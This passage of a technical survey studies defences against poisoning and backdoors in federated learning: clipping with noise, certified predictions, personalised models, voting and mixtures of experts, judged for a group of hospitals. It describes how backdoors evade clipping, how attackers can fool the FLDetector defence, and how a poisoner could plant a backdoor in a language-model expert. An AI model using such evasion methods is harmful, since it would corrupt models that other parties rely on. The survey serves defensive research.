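A hospital can still run verified code on false records. To confine a hospital to changing labels, the group would need inputs that the hospital can't edit, such as test results signed by the laboratory machine. More simply, the verified code could reject any record whose input vector has a norm above some limit $C$. In softmax regression, the norm of each record's gradient is then at most $\sqrt{2}\,C$, so $A$ is at most $2\sqrt{2}\,C$ even if the attacker invents whole records. This limits general damage but not backdoors, because a record with a trigger can have an ordinary norm.

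## Limiting each party's influence with clipping and noise

A limit on input vectors works only if parties run the agreed code. The server can instead limit the length of each party's whole update, however the party produced it. If the server also adds random noise to the average, it provably bounds how much any one party can change the trained model. The bound applies to honest parties too, so it limits what the model can learn from a hospital with unusual data.

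### How the bound works

In each round, the server shortens every update longer than a maximum norm $C$ to length $C$, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_{i,t}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|\Delta_{i,t}\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\,z^2C^2 I)\right)$$

For the five hospitals that sent 2, 4, 5, 8 and 40, a limit of 8 cuts the 40 to 8 and gives an average of 5.4. The noise multiplier $z$ sets the strength of the noise. With $z=1$, the noise in this average has a standard deviation of $8/5 = 1.6$. In pooled training, the server can clip and add noise in the same way if it computes a separate update from each party's records. Centred clipping adds no noise and measures an update's length from a guess at the correct update instead of from zero.

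Researchers first used this method for privacy. Let $M(D)$ be the randomly varying model that training produces from the parties' combined data $D$. Training has party-level $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ differential privacy if, for any $D$ and $D'$ that differ in only one party's data and any set $E$ of models,

$$\Pr[M(D')\in E] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in E] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody who sees the model can learn much about any one hospital's data. The same inequality also limits poisoning, because $E$ can be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor.

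Pure $\varepsilon$-privacy means $\delta=0$. If $k$ parties collude, we can replace their honest data with poisoned data one party at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of a bad model by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so all $k$ steps multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$, a 1% chance of a bad model can rise to at most 2.7% with one malicious party, 7.4% with two and 20% with three. With five, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no protection.

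Gaussian noise always leaves $\delta$ above zero, which lets $k$ colluding parties add up to $\delta(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ to the probability. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) follows a common rule that sets $\delta$ to about $n^{-1.1}$, which is 0.0029 for 200 parties. For ten parties the rule would give 0.08, and three colluding parties could then add up to 88 percentage points to the 20%. Training with few parties therefore requires a much smaller $\delta$ than the rule gives, and so more noise.

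The inequality applies equally to poisoned data and to honest but unusual data. Suppose the model would have a 1% chance of linking a gene variant to diabetes if the tenth hospital's carriers were like those at the other hospitals. With pure privacy at $\varepsilon=1$, the tenth hospital's real records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. Strong party-level privacy therefore prevents the model from reliably learning any pattern that appears in only one party's data.

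### Why small groups lose more accuracy

The noise in each parameter of the average has a standard deviation of $zC/n$. For the same $C$ and $z$, this standard deviation is therefore a hundred times as large with ten parties as with a thousand.

The noise also grows with the size of the model. Over $d$ parameters, it has a typical length of $zC\sqrt{d}/n$, while the average of the clipped updates is never longer than $C$. With ten hospitals and $z=1$, the noise is about $0.45C$ long for a model with 20 parameters and $100C$ for one with a million. Some of the noise cancels out over many rounds, but each extra round reveals more about every party, so the server needs a larger $z$ to keep the same $\varepsilon$.

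A small group can reduce the noise by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a noise variance proportional to $C^2T\log(1/\delta)/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Ten parties can therefore have as little noise as a thousand only if their $\varepsilon$ is a hundred times as large. If the thousand had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the ten would need an $\varepsilon$ of 10, at which one party could multiply the probability of a bad model by up to about 22,000.

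In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020), ten parties trained a model to classify faces by gender. At $\varepsilon=4.7$, accuracy was only 57%, and the guarantee was still weak because it allowed one party to multiply the probability of a bad model by up to 110. At $\varepsilon=8.1$, accuracy reached 83%, but the factor rose to about 3,300. Hayes and Ohrimenko write that party-level privacy has worked when hundreds or thousands of parties each own a small part of the data. They designed party-independent training for groups of up to about twenty parties.

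### Why unusual parties lose more

Clipping changes the value that training converges to. Suppose ten hospitals fit a model with a single parameter $x$, and each pulls $x$ towards its own best value with a force equal to the distance. The best value is 0 for nine hospitals and 10 for the tenth. Without clipping, the pulls balance at $x=1$, where nine pulls of 1 offset one pull of 9. If each pull is clipped to at most $C=1$, they balance at about $x=0.11$, and more training doesn't change this. To keep the tenth hospital's full influence, the server would have to raise $C$ to 9, which would also make the noise nine times as large for everyone.

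The trade-off in choosing $C$ gets worse as the parties differ more. Some versions of the method set $C$ to the median length of the updates, which shortens the updates of almost half the parties in every round. Xie and colleagues compared several ways of clipping, and none was best on all of their datasets.

Noise also affects party-specific signals more than common ones. If only one hospital's data support a change to some parameter, that hospital can move the average by at most $C/n$, while the noise is $zC/n$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most $1/z$, however many parties join. If all $n$ hospitals support the change, the ratio can be as high as $n/z$. Adding parties thus makes common patterns easier to learn, but not patterns that only one party has. Extra rounds don't help either, because the $z^2$ required for a given $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds,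 which cancels the benefit of averaging over them.

Xie and colleagues cite two studies in which differential privacy lowered the shared model's accuracy more when the parties' data differed. Such figures don't show where accuracy drops, but the calculation above suggests that it would drop mainly for patients of a kind found at only one hospital.

### Protection against backdoors

Clipping alone can be enough to stop an attack. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people. The server used updates from 30 of them per round, including one attacker who wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so clipping rarely changed them.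 In a group of ten hospitals, though, the other 10% would be one hospital, and clipping could reduce its influence on the model.

Sun and colleagues also combined a looser limit with a little noise, too little to protect privacy. Naseri and colleagues compared both defences to full party-level privacy on four datasets, with one attacker in every round. The last column shows accuracy on clean inputs during the attack.

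| Dataset (parties) | Attack success, no defence | Clipping | Clipping and a little noise | Party-level privacy | Accuracy without and with party-level privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (2,400) | 88% | 37% | 16% | 6% ($\varepsilon=3$) | 92% → 78% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (100) | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% ($\varepsilon=2.8$) | 84% → 78% |
| Reddit, next word (51,548) | 81% | 64% | 57% | 43% ($\varepsilon=1.2$) | 20% → 16% |
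| Tweets, positive or negative (660,120) | 95% | 43% | 35% | 15% ($\varepsilon=2.2$) | 80% → 55% |

The Reddit attack figures are averages over three planted sentences. Party-level privacy gave the best protection on every dataset, but the comparison depends heavily on the clipping limit. The table's figure for clipping on digits uses a limit of 5. With a limit of 3, clipping alone reduced attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at about 90%, a much better trade-off than the 6% and 78% under party-level privacy. Weaker privacy could also protect less than clipping alone, as on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=6$, where the attack succeeded 48% of the time.

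The tweet results show that having many parties isn't enough to preserve accuracy. The server averaged updates from only about 100 of the 660,120 accounts in each round, and the noise in a round depends on that smaller number. Accuracy fell to 55% on a task with two possible answers. On the Reddit data, accuracy fell by four percentage points from 20%, which is a fifth of the correct predictions, though Naseri and colleagues describe the loss as very small.

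In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a backdoor survived party-level clipping and noise when attackers made up at least 5% of the parties in a round. A single attacker in a group of ten hospitals would exceed that share. Stricter clipping and stronger noise stopped the backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) used backdoors built on inputs that honest parties rarely have. Attackers who kept their updates within a carefully chosen length got past every defence the paper tested, including clipping and weak noise. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, honest parties could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, and their updates worked against the backdoor. Honest parties have few such examples when the backdoor uses rare inputs, so the attacker can build it up slowly through many small updates.

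### Predictions that attackers can't change

Empirical tests cover only the attacks that researchers try, while differential privacy can certify individual predictions against any attack by up to a certain number of parties. Xie and colleagues average the confidence that many randomly trained models give to each possible answer. Let $F_1$ be the average confidence in the top answer and $F_2$ in the runner-up. Under pure privacy, $k$ attackers can lower $F_1$ to no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}F_1$ and raise $F_2$ to no more than $e^{k\varepsilon}F_2$. The top answer therefore can't change if

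$$k \;<\; \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\log\frac{F_1}{F_2}$$

With confidences of 90% and 10%, the prediction is safe against one attacker at $\varepsilon=1$ and two at $\varepsilon=0.5$. But if the extra noise at $\varepsilon=0.5$ lowers the confidences to 70% and 30%, the prediction isn't safe against even one attacker, so too much privacy can weaken the certificate.

In the experiments, 200 parties with similar data trained models to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. The best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.63, which gave 97% accuracy on clean images. Even the most secure predictions were safe against only about four attackers, or 2% of the parties. That number fell when the parties' data differed more, mainly because the models were less accurate and less confident.

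The certificates also required 1,000 trained models, and using all of them multiplies the total privacy loss by 1,000. Using fewer models, Xie and colleagues certified predictions on CIFAR-10 against up to four attackers with a total privacy loss of $\varepsilon = 10.15$, but at only 80% statistical confidence.

Ten parties could protect individual records instead of whole parties, which requires much less noise. Xie and colleagues tested this with ten parties and certified digit predictions against about 12 poisoned records at $\varepsilon\approx0.4$. A hospital that controls 2,000 records could easily poison more than that.

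### Limits on privacy, robustness and accuracy together

No method can avoid all of these losses. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, studied record-level privacy when parties don't trust the server and add the noise themselves. If each party has $m$ records and up to $f$ parties may be attackers, the error must be at least of order

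$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2nm^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

The first term is the error due to privacy, and the third is the error due to robustness, which grows with the gradient dissimilarity $G$. The middle term is the additional error from having both. The proof requires a small $\varepsilon$ and omits logarithmic factors. With 2,000 records per hospital, $m^2$ is four million, so record-level privacy can add little error even for a small group of hospitals.

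Party-level privacy removes that advantage. Xiang and colleagues proved a corresponding limit on the squared gradient with a trusted server:

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 \;+\; \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}$$

The number of records per party doesn't appear in the robustness or privacy term, because in the worst case a party's records are all identical. With ten hospitals, one attacker, 20 parameters, $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and $\delta=0.01$, the robustness term is $0.1G^2$ and the privacy term is about $1.25G^2$, before constants. With a thousand parties and the same share of attackers, the privacy term is 10,000 times smaller if $\delta$ stays the same. Both terms contain $G^2$, so heterogeneity makes both larger. Attackers add little to the privacy term when most parties are honest, because the factor $1+f/n$ is then always below 1.5.

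The choice of aggregation rule still matters, because the server must add enough noise to hide the largest change that one party can cause. With six parties at +1 and five at −1, if one party switches from +1 to −1, the mean moves by 0.18 but the median moves by 2, so the median needs eleven times as much noise. Xiang and colleagues tested several rules on image data from 1,000 parties, 250 of them malicious, with two classes of image per party. Of the rules in their framework, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping achieved useful accuracy with party-level noise, and the trimmed mean was consistently the best.

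Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, studied how noise that the parties add themselves affects the gap between a model's error on training data and on new data when some parties are attackers. As noise increases, their bounds on this gap first rise, then fall because strong noise prevents attackers from detecting and exploiting individual honest records. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee a more accurate model, since noise also makes the training data harder to fit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, found that noise added by the parties can also hide malicious updates from defences that look for unusual ones.

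These theories leave out much of the harm to unusual parties. Allouah and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues assume that no gradient is longer than $C$, so clipping never shortens a gradient in their proofs. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) points out that this assumption is common in privacy theory but fails even for simple quadratic losses. The ten hospitals with best values of 0 and 10 have quadratic losses, and clipping removed most of the tenth hospital's influence before the server added any noise.

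## Giving each party its own model

All the defences so far produce a single model that every party shares, so the server has to keep or suppress a pattern that only one party's data support. That choice matters less if parties can use different models. Suppose again that most carriers of a gene variant at the tenth hospital are diabetic, and nobody knows whether the link is real or planted. The tenth hospital can keep the link in its own model, while a robust rule keeps it out of the models the other nine use. The tenth hospital's carriers still benefit if the link is real, and the link misleads only that hospital if the hospital invented it.

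Each hospital still wants to learn from the others because it has only 2,000 records. It has to decide how much to let the group influence its model, since the group may include attackers.

### Mixing a party's own loss with the group's

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, let each honest party $i$ train its own model $\theta_i$ to minimise

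$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\ell(\theta_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the party's own loss and $\ell$ is the average loss of the honest parties. The collaboration level $\lambda$ runs from 0, which means training alone, to 1, which means ordinary joint training. The party can't compute $\ell$ because it doesn't know who is honest, so it takes steps of size $\eta$ using a robust aggregate $R_i$ of all the parties' gradients:

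$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\left[(1-\lambda)\nabla\ell_i(\theta_i) + \lambda R_i\right]$$

Every party has to compute a gradient for every other party's model as well as its own, so with ten hospitals, each computes ten gradients per round instead of one. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that this is inefficient and use the method mainly to study how much collaboration is worthwhile.

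### The best level for estimating an average

The trade-off is easiest to see when each hospital only wants to know the average of some measurement among its own kind of patient. Let $\mu_i$ be the true average at hospital $i$. The hospital has $m$ records with variance $\sigma^2$, so its local average has a squared error of $\sigma^2/m$. It combines this local average with a robust aggregate of all the hospitals' averages, giving them weights of $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. With $h$ honest parties, the expected squared error of the result is at most

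$$3\left\{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 - 2\left(1-\tfrac1h\right)\lambda + \left(1-\tfrac1h\right)(1+\kappa)\lambda^2\right] + \lambda^2\left(D_i^2 + \kappa\Delta^2\right)\right\}$$

The 1 in the square brackets represents the error of the local average, the next term is the reduction from using other parties' records, and the last term is the sampling noise that enters with the aggregate. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ limits the aggregation rule's squared error to $\kappa$ times the variance among honest parties.

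The remaining terms come from differences among the honest parties. $D_i^2$ is the squared distance between hospital $i$'s true average and the honest parties' overall average, and it would matter even without attackers. $\Delta^2$ is the mean of these squared distances over all honest parties. It counts only in proportion to $\kappa$, because it measures how easily attackers can hide among those differences.

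The bound is lowest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\left(1-\frac1h\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{m}}{(1+\kappa)\left(1-\frac1h\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + D_i^2 + \kappa\Delta^2}$$

The numerator is large when a party has few or noisy records and so needs help. The denominator grows with the attackers' influence and with the differences between parties. If the parties are identical and there are no attackers, $\lambda^*$ is 1.

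In this example, one of ten hospitals is an attacker, $\sigma^2/m = 1$, and $\kappa = 0.125$, the lowest value any rule can have with one attacker in ten. The table gives the best $\lambda$ and the bound on the error, scaled so that the bound for training alone is 1.

| $D_i^2$ and $\Delta^2$ | Best $\lambda$ | Bound at the best $\lambda$ | Bound at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
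| both 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| both 4 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 4.72 |

Full collaboration is almost as good as the best level of collaboration when the hospitals are identical. When they differ a lot, full collaboration is nearly five times worse than training alone, while the best level is still slightly better than training alone.

Hospitals in the same group can also choose different values of $\lambda$. Suppose eight honest hospitals have the same true average and the ninth differs from it by 2.25. The best $\lambda$ is 0.79 for each of the eight and 0.18 for the ninth. The eight get most of the benefit of joining, and the ninth relies mainly on its own records. If the group used one common estimate, the ninth hospital's bound would be over four times as high as if it had not joined.

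The formula minimises a loose upper bound on the error, which at $\lambda = 0$, for instance, is three times the true error. Allouah and colleagues therefore compared the formula with simulations. In their default setting, 100 of 600 parties were attackers, each party had 20 records with a standard deviation of 15, and the honest parties' true averages had a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives a best $\lambda$ of 0.59 in this setting, 0.74 without attackers and 0.49 with 150 attackers.

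The best levels in the simulations followed trends very similar to the predicted ones. With 150 attackers, choosing the right $\lambda$ halved the error compared with training alone. When the researchers made the records noisier, the best $\lambda$ rose but never reached 1, because noisier records also make attackers harder to spot.

### When training alone is best

For yes-or-no classification, Allouah and colleagues derive a similar formula. It omits constants and assumes strictly bowl-shaped losses:

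$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{\sqrt{P/m} - \Phi_i}{(b/n)\,G^2}$$

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. $P$ measures how flexible the model is, so $\sqrt{P/m}$ is roughly the error that comes from having only $m$ records. $\Phi_i$ limits how much any model's expected loss can differ between party $i$'s data and the honest parties' combined data. In the denominator, $b/n$ is the share of attackers and $G$ is the gradient dissimilarity.

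If $\Phi_i$ is larger than $\sqrt{P/m}$, the party should train alone, even without attackers. For a linear model with 20 parameters, $\sqrt{P/m}$ is about 0.32 with 200 records and 0.1 with 2,000, so a hospital that collects more records should leave the group at smaller differences. Without attackers, the optimal level under the formula is either full collaboration or none. Intermediate levels become useful when there are attackers, because the attackers' effect on the error floor is proportional to $\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, that effect is a quarter of its size at full collaboration.

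Some collaboration was always worthwhile in the averaging problem, where the penalty for heterogeneity grows with $\lambda^2$. In classification the penalty grows with $\lambda$, so even a little collaboration can do more harm than good.

*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) seems to conflict with this, because it recommends cooperating despite attackers when the honest parties differ a lot and have few records. But it evaluates models on the parties' combined distribution, which puts a local model at a disadvantage because it was trained without the other parties' data. Allouah and colleagues evaluate a model on the party's own distribution. A hospital that wants good predictions for its current patients should evaluate on its own distribution, while one that expects its patients to change may prefer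 the combined one.

Experiments with 20 parties support the main predictions. Allouah and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST digits and a linear classifier to detect phishing, with up to nine attackers who reversed their gradients. Each party's test data had the same mix of labels as its training data. With nine attackers, full collaboration had accuracy below 50%, even though the server used a trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing. With three or six attackers and few records per party, an intermediate $\lambda$ gave the best accuracy on MNIST. On the phishing data, when each party had more records, it took a smaller share of attackers for training alone to become more accurate than full collaboration.

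These comparisons use the best $\lambda$, selected after seeing how every level performed. A real party would have to choose $\lambda$ using its own validation records, and could easily choose badly if it had only a few. Including $\lambda = 0$ among the options serves the same purpose as the rule that releases the shared model only if it beats the local one.

A low $\lambda$ may also give less protection against backdoors than the formulas suggest. Suppose one parameter matters only for inputs that contain a trigger. The hospital's own records never contain the trigger, so its gradient for that parameter is zero. The same value of the parameter then minimizes the mixed loss for every $\lambda$ above zero, so a low $\lambda$ only slows training. The theory doesn't cover this case because it applies only when each party's own loss determines every parameter. More generally, a hospital can't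 use its own records to check what it learns from others about patients it has never seen.

### Pulling personal models towards a shared one

Ditto, a method from 2021, trains a shared model and then gives each party a personal model. The personal model is trained to minimise the party's own loss plus a penalty for its distance from the shared model. As the penalty gets stronger, the personal model goes from almost the same as a local model to almost the same as the shared one.

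A poisoner can still corrupt the shared model, and the penalty then pulls every personal model towards it. A party's own records counteract this pull if they contradict the poison. But when they contain no relevant information, as with a backdoor trigger, the personal model takes the shared model's value, however weak the penalty. According to Allouah and colleagues, Ditto's theory of robustness covers only linear regression with attackers who send random noise.

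*Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for personalised federated learning, compares Ditto with other methods on real-world data, without attackers. Fine-tuning here means each party keeps training the common model on its own records. Lower squared errors are better.

| Method | Vehicle sensors, 23 parties (accuracy) | Exam scores, 139 schools (squared error) | Alzheimer's images, 9 parties (squared error) |
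|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 93.67% | 0.0121 | 0.0177 |
| One common model | 88.59% | 0.0130 | 0.0141 |
| Common model with fine-tuning | 93.85% | 0.0116 | 0.0124 |
| Ditto | 93.77% | 0.0114 | 0.0134 |

On the vehicle data, the common model was five points less accurate than models the parties trained alone, and personalisation did little more than recover the loss. These parties gain almost nothing by joining, so even a small risk of poisoning would be a reason to stay out. On the Alzheimer's images, the common model was more accurate than models trained alone, and the personalised models were better still, so those parties would have more to gain from a good defence.

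Personalisation doesn't always recover the lost accuracy. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) found that when parties differed strongly, most personalised methods and a single model trained on all the data were less accurate than training alone. The paper's method, FedMosaic, was more accurate than both training alone and the single model. With this method, the parties exchange predictions on a public dataset instead of model parameters, and each party's predictions count more on the kinds of data it knows well. A poisoner could still submit false predictions, but could not send arbitrary parameters.

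### Sharing only part of the model

A neural network can also be split into a shared part and a personal part. The shared part, called the representation, turns an input into a list of features, and each party's own output layer turns those features into a prediction. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) combined this design with robust aggregation in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*. In each round, a party first fits its output layer to its own data, then keeps that layer fixed while it computes an update for the representation. The server combines only the representation updates.

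Giving each party its own model can remove the part of the error floor that comes from differences between parties. Hospitals that diagnose diabetes at different blood-sugar levels need different output layers, but they can all use the same representation of patient data. Once each hospital has fitted its own output layer, their updates to the representation no longer conflict. Toso and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the remaining error shrinks with more records and more training rounds, provided that the attackers' influence is small enough and training starts close to a good representation.

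The researchers tested the design with five attackers in each round, alongside 50 honest parties in two image tasks and 20 in a task on exam scores. In one attack, the attackers copied an honest party, and in another they sent updates 1.5 standard deviations from the honest parties' average.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the personalised models were 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points more accurate than a single robustly trained model. On handwritten characters split by writer, they were 18.9 to 22.1 points more accurate. In predicting exam scores at 139 schools, their squared error was 3.5% to 17.7% lower.

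However, the CIFAR-10 improvement exaggerates the benefit of collaboration. Each party trained and tested on photographs from the same two of the ten classes. A personal output layer can learn to choose between those two, whereas the common model has to choose among all ten. Guessing randomly between the right two classes would score about 50%, more than the 46% to 47% that the common model scored under the copying attack. The personalised models reached about 88.5%, but without results for parties training alone, it isn't clear how much of that came from the shared representation.

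Attackers can't directly change another party's output layer in this design, but they can corrupt the features it uses. The experiments didn't include backdoors. The theory also assumes that every honest party's data cover every feature, which rules out cases such as a gene variant found at only one hospital. If the shared part doesn't learn to represent the variant, no output layer can use it. A robust rule could therefore still remove what an unusual hospital needs, even though it has its own output layer.

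### Voting over separately trained models

Parties can avoid shared training. In *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), each party trains a model on its own data and submits it. The servers discard models with low accuracy on the parties' combined validation records. They then classify a new input by taking the most common prediction among the remaining models. The filtering and voting run under secure multiparty computation, a form of cryptography that keeps the submitted models and validation records hidden.

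Each dishonest party can then affect only one vote by poisoning its data. This is a large improvement over ordinary joint training, in which one poisoned party among 20 made a backdoor succeed 100% of the time and an attack on selected inputs succeed more than 83% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues report that SafeNet greatly reduced the success of backdoors while keeping accuracy high in tests with up to nine poisoned parties among 20.

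The number of attackers the vote can withstand depends on how strongly the honest models agree. Suppose the answer is yes or no and all 20 models pass the accuracy filter. With one attacker, at least 11 of the 19 honest models must be right to win the vote outright, and with nine attackers, all 11 honest models must be. Inputs on which the honest models disagree are therefore the easiest to attack.

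Voting also overrides parties with unusual data. If only one hospital's model has learned the link between the gene variant and diabetes, the other models outvote it. The accuracy filter may even discard that model, because the model could do badly on other hospitals' patients. The hospital could keep using its model for its own patients, but the other hospitals would learn nothing from its data.

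In the experiments, the benefits of voting remained in many settings where parties' data differed. Still, each local model learns from only one party's records. If ten hospitals each have too few patients for a model to learn a pattern, all ten local models may miss it, even though a model trained on the combined records would learn it.

### Assembling a language model from separate experts

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine separately trained parts without voting. Its language model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each piece of text.

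Every data owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters. The owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks and trains the copies on its own data to make a new expert. The original blocks serve as the public expert and stay fixed, as does the rest of the model. The owner also trains a vector that the router uses to recognise text suited to the new expert. Each new expert trains alongside the public expert, so it learns to work with that expert and, indirectly, with the other owners' experts. The owners then combine their experts, and the router compares each piece of text with all of their vectors.

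The final model has one expert trained on public data and seven trained on separate datasets, such as news, code and mathematics. It uses four of the eight experts at a time. Its average score on 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5.

However, separate training reduced performance. In a smaller test with four experts, the assembled model scored 47.8, while a model trained jointly on all the same data scored 51.5 but used about twice as much computation. A joint model given equal computation and half the data scored 46.3.

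This design suits unusual data because the router can use an expert only for its specialty. The code expert alone averaged 30.7, far below the public model, yet the assembled model gained 16 points on programming tasks. With plain parameter averaging, such a different model could damage the other parties' results.

A poisoner can't change another owner's expert, but it controls its own expert and routing vector. It could plant a backdoor in the expert and make the vector much longer, so that the router chooses that expert for text outside its specialty. Shi and colleagues did not include a poisoned expert in their main experiments. They did test whether people could extract training text from the finished model, and recovered 0.7% of the sampled mathematics documents.

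Removing a party is much easier than in ordinary joint training, because deleting its expert and routing vector removes its data's influence without retraining the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, scores for writing news fell and scores on other tasks hardly changed. Leaving out one party at a time to look for suspicious behaviour would therefore take little compute.

### What personalisation can't fix

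The smallest parties need help most, but they are least able to fine-tune a personal model reliably or check the result, because they have too few records. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning made predictions worse for 33% of the schools, which had an average of 111 records each, but for none of the nine parties with Alzheimer's images, which averaged 5,405 records each.

For example, if a hospital can spare only ten patients for validation and its model is right for 80% of patients, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The hospital couldn't tell whether a personal model was four points better or four points worse than the shared one. Choosing one setting for the whole group avoids some of this noise, but can harm parties that the setting doesn't suit.

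A personal model can also fit a party's current data too closely. Wu and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning improved accuracy on a party's own data but reduced it on other parties' data. A hospital whose patients change may need to keep adjusting its model.

When one party's personal model goes wrong, nobody else may notice. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, review twelve benchmarks and argue that federated learning makes such failures hard to detect. The server has no access to a party's data or its model's answers, and averages across parties can hide a serious problem at one of them. If the group's training has been poisoned, each hospital may have to look for backdoors by itself, using records that contain no trigger.

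Some groups also need one common model. They may want to give it to hospitals that supplied no data, offer it as a public service, or ensure that the same patient gets the same prediction everywhere. SafeNet and FlexOlmo can provide a common system, but personal output layers and different levels of $\lambda$ can't.

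## What evidence would show that the cost is acceptable

Before a group of hospitals adopts a defence, it needs to know how much accuracy each hospital would lose, how much harm the defence would prevent, and how likely an attack is. Most published experiments address only some of these questions, usually with simulated parties.

### What published evaluations leave out

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 prominent papers on defences against poisoning in federated learning. About 30% relied on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits. About half gave every party data from the same distribution, so they couldn't show how a defence affects a party with unusual data. About 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only two of the 50 papers reported how the model performed for individual parties.

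Some of these choices matter less to a group of organisations than the review suggests. Ten hospitals don't need a test that simulates training across very large numbers of devices, though the review criticises the field because only 24% of the papers ran one. Flipping labels is a realistic attack for a hospital that can change only its own records, even if it is a weak test of a rule that should withstand arbitrary updates. The lack of results for individual parties is more serious, because a small hospital can have an error of 20% when the average is 2%.

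Khan and colleagues then retested three defences under harder conditions. With 20% of the parties malicious, a model trained with the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 on CIFAR-10. Researchers who used only MNIST would have credited the trimmed mean with protection that came from the easy task.

They also divided Fashion-MNIST's clothing images among 100 parties in two ways. The first sorted the parties into groups and gave each group extra images of one class, so parties in the same group had similar data. The second gave every party its own mix of classes, and a lower $\alpha$ again made the mixes more uneven. In the attack, 20 malicious parties pushed the model in the opposite direction to the honest parties' average.

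| How the parties' data differ | No attack | Under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, small differences | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Groups, large differences | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Own mix, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Own mix, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 86% | 59% | 27 |

The two most uneven settings had almost the same accuracy without an attack, but the attack did three times as much damage in the one where each party had its own mix of data. Honest updates are more spread out in that setting, so a malicious one is harder to spot. A stronger attack, which searches in every round for the largest change that the rule lets through, lowered the 59% accuracy to 51%. These experiments measure only protection, because without plain averaging on the same splits they can't show how much accuracy the trimmed mean removes.

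The choice of attack can matter even more. A defence called FLDetector predicts each party's next update from its earlier ones and expels parties whose updates differ too much from the predictions. It caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but none on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack in which malicious parties keep their updates close to the server's predictions. In one MNIST test of this attack, FLDetector caught none of the 20 attackers and expelled 45% of the honest parties. An attacker can therefore use a defence to remove honest data, and testing with only standard attacks would not reveal this.

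The results for individual parties come from 300 FEMNIST writers, 60 of them malicious. With the trimmed mean, overall accuracy was 82% without an attack and 66% with one. Accuracy varied widely between writers in both cases, and under attack most were below 66%. Repairing the model afterwards raised overall accuracy to 74%, but most writers were again below the overall figure. When the repair relied on a detector that misjudged half of the honest parties and half of the malicious ones, it made the model worse, leaving every writer below 66%.

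Overall accuracy can also hide damage to rare classes. The same researchers removed 90% of the images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% they measured with balanced classes, but the average of the ten classes' accuracies was 27%. Hospitals that predict a rare disease should therefore report accuracy separately for patients with and without it.

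Defences are hard to compare across papers. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), points out that studies use different datasets, attacks and measures of success, and divide the data in different ways.

### How attacks fare under realistic conditions

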